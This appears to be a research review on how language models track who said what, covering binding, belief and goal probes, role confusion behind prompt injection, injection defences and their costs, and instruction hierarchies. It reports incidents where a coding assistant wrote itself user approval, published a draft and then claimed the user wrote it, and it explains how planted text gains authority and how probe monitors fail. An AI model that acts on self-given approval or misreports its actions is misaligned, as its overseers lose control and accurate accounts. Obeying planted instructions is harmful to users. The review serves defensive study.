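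where $n$ is the number of groups. This lets the curve be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The other two terms each add to the score of exactly one group, since $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The scores become probabilities in the same way as attention weights do.

Each clause in this task had three parts (a person, a style of music and an instrument), and any of them could be the answer to the question. The experimenters ran 150 interventions in Gemma 2 2B for each of the $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. They fitted the weights on 70 percent of the combinations and kept the rest for validation and testing. They then compared the formula's probabilities with the model's, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap.

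| Version of the formula | Answer comes first in its clause | Answer in the middle | Answer comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

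On average, the full formula scores 0.95, exact position alone 0.44, and a uniform guess 0.50. Exact position does worse than a uniform guess because it puts all its probability on one group, which is usually the wrong one in the middle of the list. Spreading the probability over nearby positions in a bell curve raises the score to between 0.69 and 0.84. So the older account mainly overstated how precise the order signal is, and it also missed two other signals.

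The rows without the lexical or reflexive term confirm that the reflexive term matters most when the answer comes first in its clause, as in "Who loves pie?", and the lexical term matters most when the answer comes last.

The formula adds the mechanisms' signals together, which is a simplification because the mechanisms also affect one another. For example, the lexical signal became stronger when it pointed near the positional one and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive one. The formula still fits well, and a version for Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.92 to 0.95.

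### Filler text

Real conversations are less orderly than lists, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences that contained nothing to track, such as "this is a known fact", and put up to 500 tokens of them between neighbouring groups. The mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same even when the filler made the text ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, the positional one became slightly more influential, and the answers near the positional target spread out further. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

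When the lexical signal is precise but weak and the positional signal is stronger but vague, a language model has trouble finding a single entry. This may help explain a known weakness called "lost in the middle", where models make worse use of information in the middle of a long text.

When the experimenters padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the mixture still depended mainly on the number of groups. This fits the prediction that errors grow with the number of parties and suggests that text length is not the main reason.

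### A list of 20 users

The following example extrapolates the formula to permissions, using weights invented for illustration. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test access rights, and the formula describes interventions rather than ordinary mistakes.

Suppose an office gives its assistant an alphabetical list of 20 users, each of whom may open one folder. Jana is tenth, between Ivan and Kofi. Someone asks which folder Jana may open. The answer comes last in its clause, so we can ignore the reflexive term. Let $w_{\text{pos}} = 30$, and let the width of the bell curve be 3 groups at Jana's entry and 0.5 at the first user's.

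The positional term then gives Jana's folder a score of about 4.0, Ivan's and Kofi's 3.8 each, and the folders two places away 3.2. If the lexical term adds 6 to Jana's score, the assistant is nearly always right. The table shows what happens if the lexical term weakens, for example because long notes separate the entries, assuming that the assistant picks each answer with the probability the formula gives.

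| Lexical weight | First user: right folder | Jana: right folder | Jana: Ivan's or Kofi's folder | Jana: someone else's folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | over 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| 0 | over 99.9% | 23% | 36% | 41% |

The exact percentages mean little, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Errors should be rare at the ends of the list and more common in the middle, and they should involve neighbouring users more often than chance would predict. In this example, 47 percent of the wrong answers for Jana belong to Ivan or Kofi, compared with 11 percent if the assistant chose at random among the other 19 users. Weakening the lexical term makes errors more frequent without changing how they are distributed among the other users.

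The direction of the question should also matter. Answering "Which folder may Jana open?" depends mostly on the lexical mechanism, while answering "Who may open the payroll folder?" depends mostly on the reflexive one. An administrator who tested the assistant with only the first kind of question would learn little about how well it answers the second.

Shared names can cause a different kind of error. If the list has an Alex at entry 4 and another at entry 15, the key "Alex" matches both, so we would expect the assistant to confuse them even though they are far apart.

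In the experiments, no item appeared twice in a list, but in a real access list 20 users may share three levels of access. If the assistant retrieves Kofi's level instead of Jana's and the two are the same, nobody will notice. Sorting the list by level would make most swaps between neighbours harmless, but it would also hide them from a tester. A tester can measure the error rate by giving every user a different right, asking about all 20, and noting whose right the assistant reports when it is wrong. If the errors were spread evenly over the list, the extrapolation would be wrong.

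Without waiting for that test, an office can use ordinary software to look up Jana's entry and give the assistant only that line. The assistant then has no neighbouring entries to confuse with hers.

If a message on Tuesday revokes a permission that the list granted on Monday, the assistant must combine the two. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested whether probes could read the contents of seven boxes from Llama 3.1 70B's activations after a series of operations on the boxes. The activation at the final token did not consistently contain the overall state. The model may therefore have to work out the current state from the earlier text when a question requires it. If it fails to retrieve a revocation, it would treat the old permission as still in force.

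### Who has seen what

In Maya's errand, the assistant must also keep track of what each person knows. Omar should not learn that she would pay 120 dollars, so the assistant has to represent that he doesn't know it yet. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how models do this in very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes is in the bottle and "unknown" when asked what he believes is in the cup.

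Prakash and colleagues found a recurring pattern, which they call a *lookback*, in Llama 3 70B. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as "first character". One copy, the address, sits next to information that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the place in the text where the model will need that information. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the information to the pointer's location.

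The model uses two lookbacks to answer a question about Bob's bottle. At the word "beer", it has stored references to the first character and the first object, along with a note that this is the first drink. In the first lookback, the question's pointers to Bob and the bottle retrieve that note. In the second, the model uses the note as a pointer to the word "beer" itself.

An experiment with two stories supports this account. In the original story, the correct answer is coffee, the second drink. The other story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so that the correct answer is tea, the first drink. When the experimenters copied the last token's activation from the other story into the original at layers between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the correct answer to neither. The copied activation must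 therefore have contained the drink's place in the order, not the drink itself. After layer 56, copying the activation made the model answer "tea".

If the story includes a sentence saying that Bob can watch Carla, he should also know about the coffee. The model appears to label this sentence and use another lookback to give Bob access to what Carla knows. Copying the sentence's activations from a story where he can see her changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink, but only up to about layer 23. Copying those of the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Copying both sets worked from layer 10 onwards, which suggests that the model connects the sentence with the question and answer between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues think this connection retrieves a reference to the observed character, but they can't be sure from stories with only two people.

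| Model | Correct when nobody sees the other | Correct when the story says who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Larger models tend to do better, with exceptions. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on stories about false beliefs rises with model size in the Olmo 2 family.

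These results show that capable models can use a systematic method to track beliefs, at least in stories like these. Maya's errand is harder in several ways. It involves four people, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order is a reliable guide only in short lists. The story prompts also explained how beliefs form and asked directly what a character believed, whereas nobody will ask the assistant what Omar knows before it writes to him. And nobody tells the assistant that Omar cannot see Maya's messages, so it has to infer this from who wrote to whom.

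### Whose goal is it?

Interpretability researchers have studied beliefs and simple facts much more than goals. The closest work on goals concerns the model's own next step. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 Coder 32B programming tasks with two to four parts, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the part the model is about to do. When they copied this output from a Python task to a C++ task, the model carried out the same operation in C++ up to 96 percent of the time.

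A model can't carry a goal forward indefinitely in its activations, because each transfer to a later token uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task description, compares it with the work done so far, and does what remains. To test this, they changed what a wider set of 250 attention heads read from the task description to match another task, and left the rest of the text alone. The model switched to the other task's next step about 94 percent of the time.

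All the goals in this experiment come from one task description, so it doesn't test whether a model can keep different people's goals apart. But the finding suggests a risk for agents that deal with several people. If an assistant negotiating for Maya recovers its goal by rereading the conversation, it has to find her wishes and not Omar's each time. It could start out pursuing Maya's goal and switch to Omar's twenty messages later. This is a conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by writing negotiations in which two people want opposite things and changing whose message these heads read.

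*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) identifies vectors for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text. They do not persistently track any one person's emotional state, but the model can recover that state by attending to earlier tokens, similar to how the coding model recovers its goal.

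*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* also reports that the model has distinct representations for the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's emotions. This is some evidence that models keep different people's states apart. However, "present" and "other" refer to different people each time the speaker changes, and in a conversation among Maya, Leo and Omar, "other" could refer to either of two people. A model would need something more specific to keep all three people's wishes apart.

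### When the binding is right and the answer is wrong

A model can bind facts correctly and still give a wrong answer. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces a way to read the bindings directly and compare them with the model's output. The paper uses Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

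*Propositional probes* first use simple probes to detect which names, countries, occupations and foods a model's activations represent. They then assign each country, occupation or food to the name with the most similar binding label, which yields statements such as "Carol lives in Italy".

Feng and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that contains these labels. They first erased the labels by moving both people's labels to the midpoint between them, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which small changes to the activations for a name and a country would make the model answer correctly again. Fifty directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough to capture the binding. Swapping two people's activations along these directions also swapped their countries in the model's answers. This worked even in texts about three people, though the calculation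 had used only texts about two.

The experimenters then tried to make the model answer wrongly. In one test, they put "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In another, they trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The table shows how often all six facts about the two people were right.

| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 97% |
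| Simple sentences, told to answer the opposite | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% |
| Short stories, told to answer the opposite | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% |

The probes were about as accurate with the misleading instruction as without it. The 9 percent in the last row comes from a strict test, in which one wrong fact out of six makes the whole text count as wrong. On a measure that gives partial credit, the probes scored 0.68 and the model's answers scored 0.

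We should expect the right binding to survive the misleading instruction, because a model has to represent the correct answer to give the opposite on purpose. In the terms used for Maya's medication list, the test shows that the output can be wrong without a tracking failure, but it doesn't show that most wrong outputs arise this way.

A test of gender bias examined a more everyday kind of mistake. The texts stated the gender of two people with different occupations, sometimes against the stereotype, as with a female chief executive. The model's answers were often biased towards the stereotype. The probes were also biased, but significantly less so. Feng and colleagues infer that the stereotype affects both how the model binds the facts and how it uses them afterwards. The effect on binding fits the prediction that a typical filler tends to take over a role, although here the text stated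 the facts clearly.

A similar stereotype for an assistant might be that whoever sounds official has authority. A probe could catch the resulting mistake by reading the correct binding if the stereotype distorted only the answer, but if it distorted the binding itself, the probe's output would contain the same mistake as the assistant's answer.

The method is also far from ready to monitor Maya's errand. Feng and colleagues tested only one model, small by current standards, and chose the possible names, countries, occupations and foods in advance. With three people, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third. The probes also extract a text's claims without recording who made them, so they would presumably report a stranger's false claim of authorisation as fact.

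## How language models judge who is speaking

An assistant can retrieve every fact in a conversation correctly and still be wrong about who stated it. If the stranger's email contains a request that reads like one of Maya's, the assistant has to recognise that it came from an email in her mailbox, not from Maya herself. Role tags should identify the source, but the wording also gives clues. Requests for help don't read like web pages, and a model's reasoning has its own recognisable style.

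Ye and colleagues found that such clues outweigh the tags in the models they studied. In what they call *role confusion*, the model represents untrusted text as if it came from the trusted source it resembles, and the text gains that source's authority. If they are right, many successful attacks on assistants begin with a failure to track who is speaking, and teaching a model which source outranks which will not help much while it misidentifies the source.

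### A probe that can learn only the tag

Ye and colleagues trained their role probes on identical web passages under different tags, so a probe couldn't learn to recognise a role by its style. They also left out the activations at the tags and used filler text to keep the passages at comparable positions. The probes therefore had to learn how a tag changes the model's representation of the text it encloses.

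For each token, the probe returns a probability for every role. A token's *user score* is the probability for the user role, and its *reasoning score* is the probability for the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

They then applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned before each answer. With the correct tags, the reasoning scored an average of 85 percent as reasoning. It still scored 83 percent when they removed all the tags, even though the probes had been trained only on the effects of tags. When they put the whole conversation under the user tag, the reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning and 2 percent as user text.

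One conversation is weak evidence, so the researchers ran a larger test with 200 conversations and four models. They measured the score of user-written text under its correct tag and then under the tool tag. The second condition resembles the stranger's email, which arrives as tool output but may sound like a user's message.

| Model | User score under the user tag | User score under the tool tag | Tool score under the tool tag |
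|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

A model that judged roles by the tags would have a user score near zero in the middle column. The tool tag had even less effect on text in the style of the model's own answers, which kept 85 to 98 percent of its probability on the assistant role.

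The tags do have some effect, since the tool score was at most about 5 percent under the user tag. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) also found that in three of four open model families, much of a planted instruction's authority came from genuine role markers rather than from the look of the text.

A high user score also doesn't prove that the model has lost track of the real tag. Suppose one number in the activation responds to both tags and style, and another responds weakly to tags alone. A probe trained on neutral web text could rely mostly on the first number to tell the tags apart. It would mistake user-style text in tool output for user text, even though the second number still reflected the real tag. Ye and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say tags and style share a feature only "up to overlapping linear projections".

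An experimenter could test whether a model represents the source of a text separately from its style by training a probe to identify the source, using text in which every style occurs under every tag. If the probe worked on new text, the model would have the correct source available but fail to use it.

### Does the confusion cause the obedience?

To connect role confusion with behaviour, Ye and colleagues had an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarise web pages that contained a planted command. The command was the same in all 1,000 trials, but the text around it varied in how strongly it suggested a trusted source. The agent obeyed in 2 percent of the trials where the command had the lowest user scores and in 70 percent of those where it had the highest. The researchers could calculate the scores before the agent wrote anything.

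Some imitations may have been better attacks for other reasons and also happened to raise the user score, so a regression controlled for the kind of source the text imitated. With that control, the user score still had a coefficient of 6.01, so ten more percentage points of user score went with about $e^{0.601} \approx 1.8$ times the odds of obedience.

A second experiment used untrusted text that imitated the model's own reasoning. When the researchers rewrote this text in ordinary prose without changing its argument, its reasoning score fell from 79 to 29 percent and its success rate from 61 to 10 percent. Because they changed the style themselves, this is good evidence that style affects obedience. It doesn't establish that style does so by changing how the model represents the text's role, since the rewriting may have changed other features the model responds to.

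To test that, an experimenter has to change the activations without changing the text. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this for a related kind of role in *Readable Before Actionable*. They asked whether a model distinguishes a command the user wants carried out from the same command given as material to work on. For example, a user can ask a model to execute the request "Calculate 24 plus 76" or to summarise a note that contains it.

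The probe could have relied on quotation marks to identify the role, so in the strictest test Yu and colleagues reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.92 in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. (AUROC is the chance that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier given only lengths, positions and punctuation scored 0.51.

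Yu and colleagues next calculated a direction $d$ of length 1, pointing from the average activation for material to the average for instructions. They took 100 pairs of requests, where one request needed a weather tool and the other a calculator, and replaced only the part of the calculator request's activation that lies along $d$:

$$h' = h + d\,\big(d \cdot (h_{\text{weather}} - h)\big).$$

Replacing the part along $d$ at layers 18 to 22 of Qwen made the model choose the weather tool in 82 to 98 percent of cases. Replacing everything except that part did so in only 4 to 7 percent. At layers 8 to 16, replacing the part along $d$ never changed the choice.

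These effects are large, but it is doubtful that role causes them. Both requests in each pair were genuine user instructions and so had the same role, so a direction that carried only role should have made little difference. The direction presumably also carries information about which tool to call. Yu and colleagues themselves describe the test as measuring sensitivity along the direction, not the effect of changing role alone.

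They also studied attacks using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent. At one late layer, the role direction separated the runs where Qwen followed the planted instruction from those where it resisted, with an AUROC of 0.84. Although the direction predicted whether an attack would succeed, editing the activations along it did little to stop attacks in a test on Slack messages, where the success rate stayed close to its original 35 percent. Editing along a direction calculated from earlier successful and unsuccessful attacks reduced the rate to 21 percent.

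This doesn't refute the claim about role confusion, because Yu and colleagues ran most of their tests on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their role direction distinguishes instructions from material within a user's message, not the user tag from the tool tag. But it does show that a separate experiment is needed to tell whether something that predicts a model's behavior also causes it. The direct test would use Ye and colleagues' probes to move the activations of planted text from the user role towards the tool role, and check whether the agent then stops obeying that text.

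### What else a probe may have learned

The original four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and all the trials with the planted command ran on the smallest. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) extended the comparison to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, with 2,000 attacks on each. They adapted the role probe to measure how much planted text resembled system text. The probe separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma. It separated failed attacks from harmless inputs less well, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.76.

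The association therefore holds in other models, though Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, call their adaptation exploratory. A rival measure, how far the model's attention had moved away from the trusted instruction, was better at identifying successful attacks, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.89. This may be because misjudging the source is one of several ways planted text gains influence, or because attention is closer to the final decision.

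Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, give a more general reason for caution. They examined the probes that developers use as low-compute monitors for planted instructions. In the usual test, position in the conversation and text length were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model's activations.

They then compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the planted text. The usual probes flagged a median of 80 percent of these harmless moments, and they also flagged 98 percent of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data reduced these figures to 17 and 11 percent. However, in applications not included in the training data, the retrained probes caught 58 percent of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95 percent for the usual probes.

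The role probes are less open to this objection because Ye and colleagues matched the wording and position of their training passages from the start. They didn't do this for the tomato conversation, where the reasoning always followed a question, so its position might have contributed to its score. Repeating the test with the turns in random order would show how much position mattered.

### Position as a substitute for role

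Position matters for system text. When Ye and colleagues put a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation with no other tags, gpt-oss-20b's activations there had a system score of only about 5 percent, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100 percent. In a separate set of 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the balance between system and user scores predicted with an AUROC of 0.74 which instruction the model would follow, compared with 0.59 for text length.

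Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that training meant to teach roles can teach position instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the system text set a task, such as classifying a question, and the user text supplied the material. The model became much better at resisting attacks. But when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers stayed largely the same, because it had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions wherever they appeared.

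Adding examples with the contents swapped corrected this and further improved the model's resistance. But the model turned out to rely on another shortcut, which was to treat whatever text came first as privileged. Putting a few harmless general sentences before the main instruction reduced its accuracy on one test from 100 percent to below 50 percent. Shifting the main instruction's position numbers away from the start, without changing the text, had a similar effect.

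Wang and colleagues expect more patches of this kind to expose more shortcuts. They proposed leaving a gap between the position numbers of system and user text, which gives every token a clearer sign of its role, and they report substantial gains.

A model can pass a test for the wrong reason. An assistant may follow a privacy rule only because the rule always comes first in its prompt, and then fail when an update adds a paragraph of company policy above it. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a security-trained version of GPT-3.5 refused restricted requests 99.8 percent of the time when a user told it to drop the restrictions, and 99.2 percent of the time when the system text did. This model would score very well on a test of resistance alone, but it hardly distinguished a user's attempt to change the policy from a change by the party entitled to make one.

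### An assistant that approved its own question

An assistant can mistake the source of a message even when nobody is attacking it. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, by the programmer Dwyer (2026), describes two incidents with Anthropic's coding assistant. In one, Dwyer asked it for a preview of an article and a list of the five worst errors. The assistant listed them, then wrote itself a reply, as if from Dwyer, saying that the errors were intentional and that it should publish the draft. It did so, and when Dwyer asked about this, it insisted that he had written the message. In the other incident, it asked whether to continue an incomplete search for flights, then answered as Dwyer that it had done enough.

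A few months later, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collected similar reports from other people. One user's assistant told itself to dismantle a server, then attributed the instruction to the user. Another asked whether it should commit its progress (save its changes to the project's record) and took its own question as approval.

In each case the assistant gave itself a role that belonged to its principal. This kind of swap error defeats the common safeguard of requiring an assistant to ask before it acts. Maya might let her assistant draft an agreement with the clinic on condition that it asks her before accepting. If it can mistake its own words for her answer, the condition protects her only when the software separately checks that she replied.

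Dwyer blamed the harness, the software that runs the model and assembles its input, for labelling some of the model's internal messages as the user's. That would explain why the assistant was so confident. After the second article reached a wide audience, several readers doubted this explanation because people had seen the same problem with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. Dwyer added their objection to the article and noted that the problem seems to occur when a conversation nears the maximum length the model can process. Neither article reports a reply from Anthropic.

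The assistant's confidence doesn't favour either explanation. If the harness had put the message under the user tag, the assistant would have been reading its input correctly. If the message was under the assistant tag but the model took it for user text because of its style, the model would probably make the same mistake when asked who wrote it. Role confusion makes the second explanation plausible, though the published comparisons put user-style text under tool tags, not assistant tags. A record of the exact input, including its tags, would settle any individual case. The fix depends on which explanation is right, since correcting the harness won't help a model that ignores correct labels.

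These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often the error happens. People are also more likely to notice the error when the assistant approves something harmful than when it approves what they would have approved anyway.

### Several people under one tag

In group conversations, several users usually share the user tag, so an assistant has to tell them apart in some other way. In the studies Chen and colleagues reviewed, assistants misidentified both the speaker and the person being addressed. They also repeated answers that someone else had already given and replied to remarks people had made to each other. Some merged the beliefs or vocabulary of several participants, and others confused the person they should answer with people who were only listening.

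The review cites voice assistants that mistook a nearby person, or someone with a similar voice, for the main user, a problem that written conversations don't have. The other person's words could then change a request in progress or give access to the main user's information. If Leo complains in the background while Maya dictates her instructions, the model may receive his complaint as part of her message.

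When a separate program transcribes the speech, its mistakes are passed on to the language model. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, compared systems that transcribe a series of meetings and have to recognise the same speakers each time. They point out that assigning a word to the wrong speaker can attach a commitment to the wrong person, while omitting a word loses information. Their own product had the lowest average error rate, at 47 percent, and the next best system had 55 percent. The recordings were difficult, with a lot of overlapping speech, and the rates count misheard words as well as wrong speakers, so they don't show how often a commitment is attributed to the wrong person.

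Writing a name in front of each message helps the model tell the participants apart, but a name is ordinary text that anyone can type, so it is less secure than a role tag, which the software adds.

### Training models to keep the source in mind

One response to role confusion is to teach models to recognise attacks. Ye and colleagues argue that this would lead to over-refusal when the model can't tell sources apart. A model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning must also distrust its real reasoning, and one that learns to distrust certain requests in web pages must also distrust them when they come from the user.

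Other methods are meant to make the source of text clearer. ISE adds a learned source vector to each token's *embedding*, the vector that represents the token when it enters the first layer. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of text that the model should treat as data. SecAlign instead trains the model to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction over those that follow the planted one. DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the input.

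*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how these methods affect the handling of text that merely looks like an instruction. Suppose the task is to list the universities in a document that contains a planted question about Stanford. A model that obeys the planted text answers the question, one that treats it as data includes Stanford in the list, and one that suppresses it leaves Stanford out. Most earlier tests scored the last two the same because neither obeyed the planted text. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,168 such tasks, which also included translation, editing and counting.

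| Version of the model | Obeyed the planted text | Treated it as data | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 50% | 8% |
| With ISE | 14% | 54% | 20% |
| With ASIDE | 6% | 40% | 25% |
| With SecAlign | 1% | 67% | 26% |
| With DefensiveTokens | 2% | 38% | 54% |

(The rows don't add up to 100 percent, because a model can obey a question and also translate it, and some answers fit none of the categories.)

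All four methods made the model safer but also made it drop more text. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens reached nearly the same safety in different ways. SecAlign turned many of the original failures into correct handling, while DefensiveTokens mostly turned them into omissions. This difference matters for Maya's errand, which involves many instructions that an assistant should include in its summary without obeying. For example, Leo's discharge papers may say to call the ward if the wound turns red, and Omar may ask her to confirm by Friday. An assistant that avoids every attack by leaving out such sentences fails at the job.

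Further training recovered much of the loss. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version to prefer treating planted text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which this training excluded, the share of planted text the model ignored fell from 54 to 17 percent, and it still obeyed less than 1 percent of the time. So making a model safer doesn't have to cause the full loss, at least for attacks that don't adapt to the defence.

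Where the source remains uncertain, the right choice depends on what each mistake costs. If $C_{\text{obey}}$ is the cost of obeying a planted instruction and $C_{\text{drop}}$ the cost of losing a legitimate sentence, an assistant that must either keep or drop a passage should drop it when the probability of an attack exceeds

$$\frac{C_{\text{drop}}}{C_{\text{drop}} + C_{\text{obey}}}.$$

If releasing Leo's medication list would be 99 times as bad as missing a sentence, the threshold is 1 percent. It rises to 50 percent when the assistant is only translating a letter and the two mistakes are equally bad. No single threshold suits both jobs, but a model that was better at recognising sources would be uncertain about fewer passages.

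### Building the source into attention

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and change how attention works. The application labels every token as coming from the operator, the assistant, the user or an outside source. The model adds a learned vector for the label to the token's embedding, and a learned number $b$ to the attention score, so that the weight position $t$ gives to position $s$ becomes proportional to

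$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}} + b(r_t, r_s)\right),$$

where $r_t$ and $r_s$ are the two labels and $d$ is again the length of the key vectors. When the assistant's own tokens attend to outside text, $b$ is strongly negative. A value of −3, for example, would reduce the weight before normalisation to about 5 percent of what it would otherwise be. Unlike a tag at the start of a passage, the label acts on every token, and an outsider can't alter it by changing the style.

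After two stages of fine-tuning, the model almost never obeyed planted instructions, including in attacks unlike those in its training and in attacks that the researchers optimised against it with full access to its weights. It still followed instructions in general about as well as the original model. But that comparison might not detect the loss that Hermon and colleagues measured. Omar's price of 135 dollars is also outside text, and a model that attends less to such text could be worse at reporting the price. The same three-way test would show whether it is.

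The method also requires access to the model's weights and an application that labels each token correctly, so a business that rents a closed model can't add it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models (2026)* argues that some structural change of this kind is unavoidable. It presents a proof that no model can prevent every such attack if trusted and untrusted text share embeddings and attention without an enforced separation. The proof doesn't establish how often a well-trained model would fail.

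Like role tags, these labels identify a channel, not a person, so they don't help when Maya pastes the stranger's email into her message. A separate label for each user would distinguish people who log in separately, but not two people who share a login.

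## Whose instructions and permissions count among several users

Knowing who wrote a message doesn't settle whether to follow it. Suppose the clinic where Omar works gives its staff a shared assistant. Ruth, the director, tells it to take no new patients this week, and Omar later tells it to book Leo, a new patient, for Tuesday. Even if the assistant attributes both messages correctly, it still has to decide whose instruction to follow.

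### Rules that rank channels

Researchers usually start from the *instruction hierarchy*, an order of priority among the sources of a model's instructions. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), Wallace and colleagues formalised it in 2024. Such an order lets researchers treat several attacks as one kind of failure, in which the model acts against a higher-priority instruction. Examples include a command planted by a stranger and a user's trick for extracting the system prompt.

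OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) directs the model to collect all the instructions that might apply and give each one the authority of the message that contains it. From highest to lowest, the levels of authority are root (fixed rules that only OpenAI sets), system (rules that OpenAI can vary between products), developer, user and guideline (defaults that the context can override). Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. The model then discards any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, is superseded by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake.

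Ruth and Omar both write as users, so if the rule that later instructions override earlier ones is read literally, Omar's booking overrides Ruth's ban because he wrote an hour later. That rule suits a single user who has changed their mind, but between colleagues it lets whoever writes last decide.

Anthropic likewise defines operators and users by their place in the conversation. Even if Ruth runs the clinic, she is a user when she types into the chat and an operator only if she writes the system prompt. An operator can tell Claude to trust a user more, up to the operator's own level, or to believe what users say about their occupation.

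Anthropic also says that if text in a user's message claims without verification to come from the operator, Claude should normally give it only a user's level of trust, but can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. In the clinic, an unverified message from "Ruth" could block a disclosure but not authorize one. That protects Leo's file, but it would also let anybody delay Omar's legitimate work by signing as the director.

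In both schemes, a ranking of colleagues would naturally go in the text written by whoever sets up the assistant. If the clinic's system text gives Ruth's instructions priority over Omar's, his booking conflicts with a higher-level rule and her ban stands. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a general version, in which markers attach a privilege number to each stretch of text, even within one message. When instructions conflict, the one with the lower number wins, and if the numbers are equal, the later one wins.

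A single ranking of users still can't express everything the clinic needs. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that authority can be specific to an action and a time, so someone allowed to direct a task isn't necessarily allowed to suspend or revoke it. Ruth outranks the nurse who visits Leo, but the nurse is allowed to read his medical notes and Ruth might not be. The assistant therefore has to exclude anyone without authority over the matter before it compares ranks.

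### Whether models follow the ranking of channels

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest case, a conflict between the system text and one user. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory requirements, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. They put one requirement in the system text and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, for a total of 1,200 cases. The six models, all from 2024, met a single requirement 75 to 91 percent of the time. When the requirements conflicted, the models followed only the system's requirement in 10 to 46 percent of cases on average.

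The models had biases that competed with the ranking. For example, all six favored lowercase text over capitals. They also didn't reliably follow the ranking even when they mentioned that the instructions conflicted. Llama-3.1-70B mentioned the conflict in 20 percent of its answers, and in those it followed the user alone more often (38 percent) than the system alone (31 percent). GPT-4o mentioned it in 12 percent of its answers and almost never followed the user alone in those, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the hierarchy.

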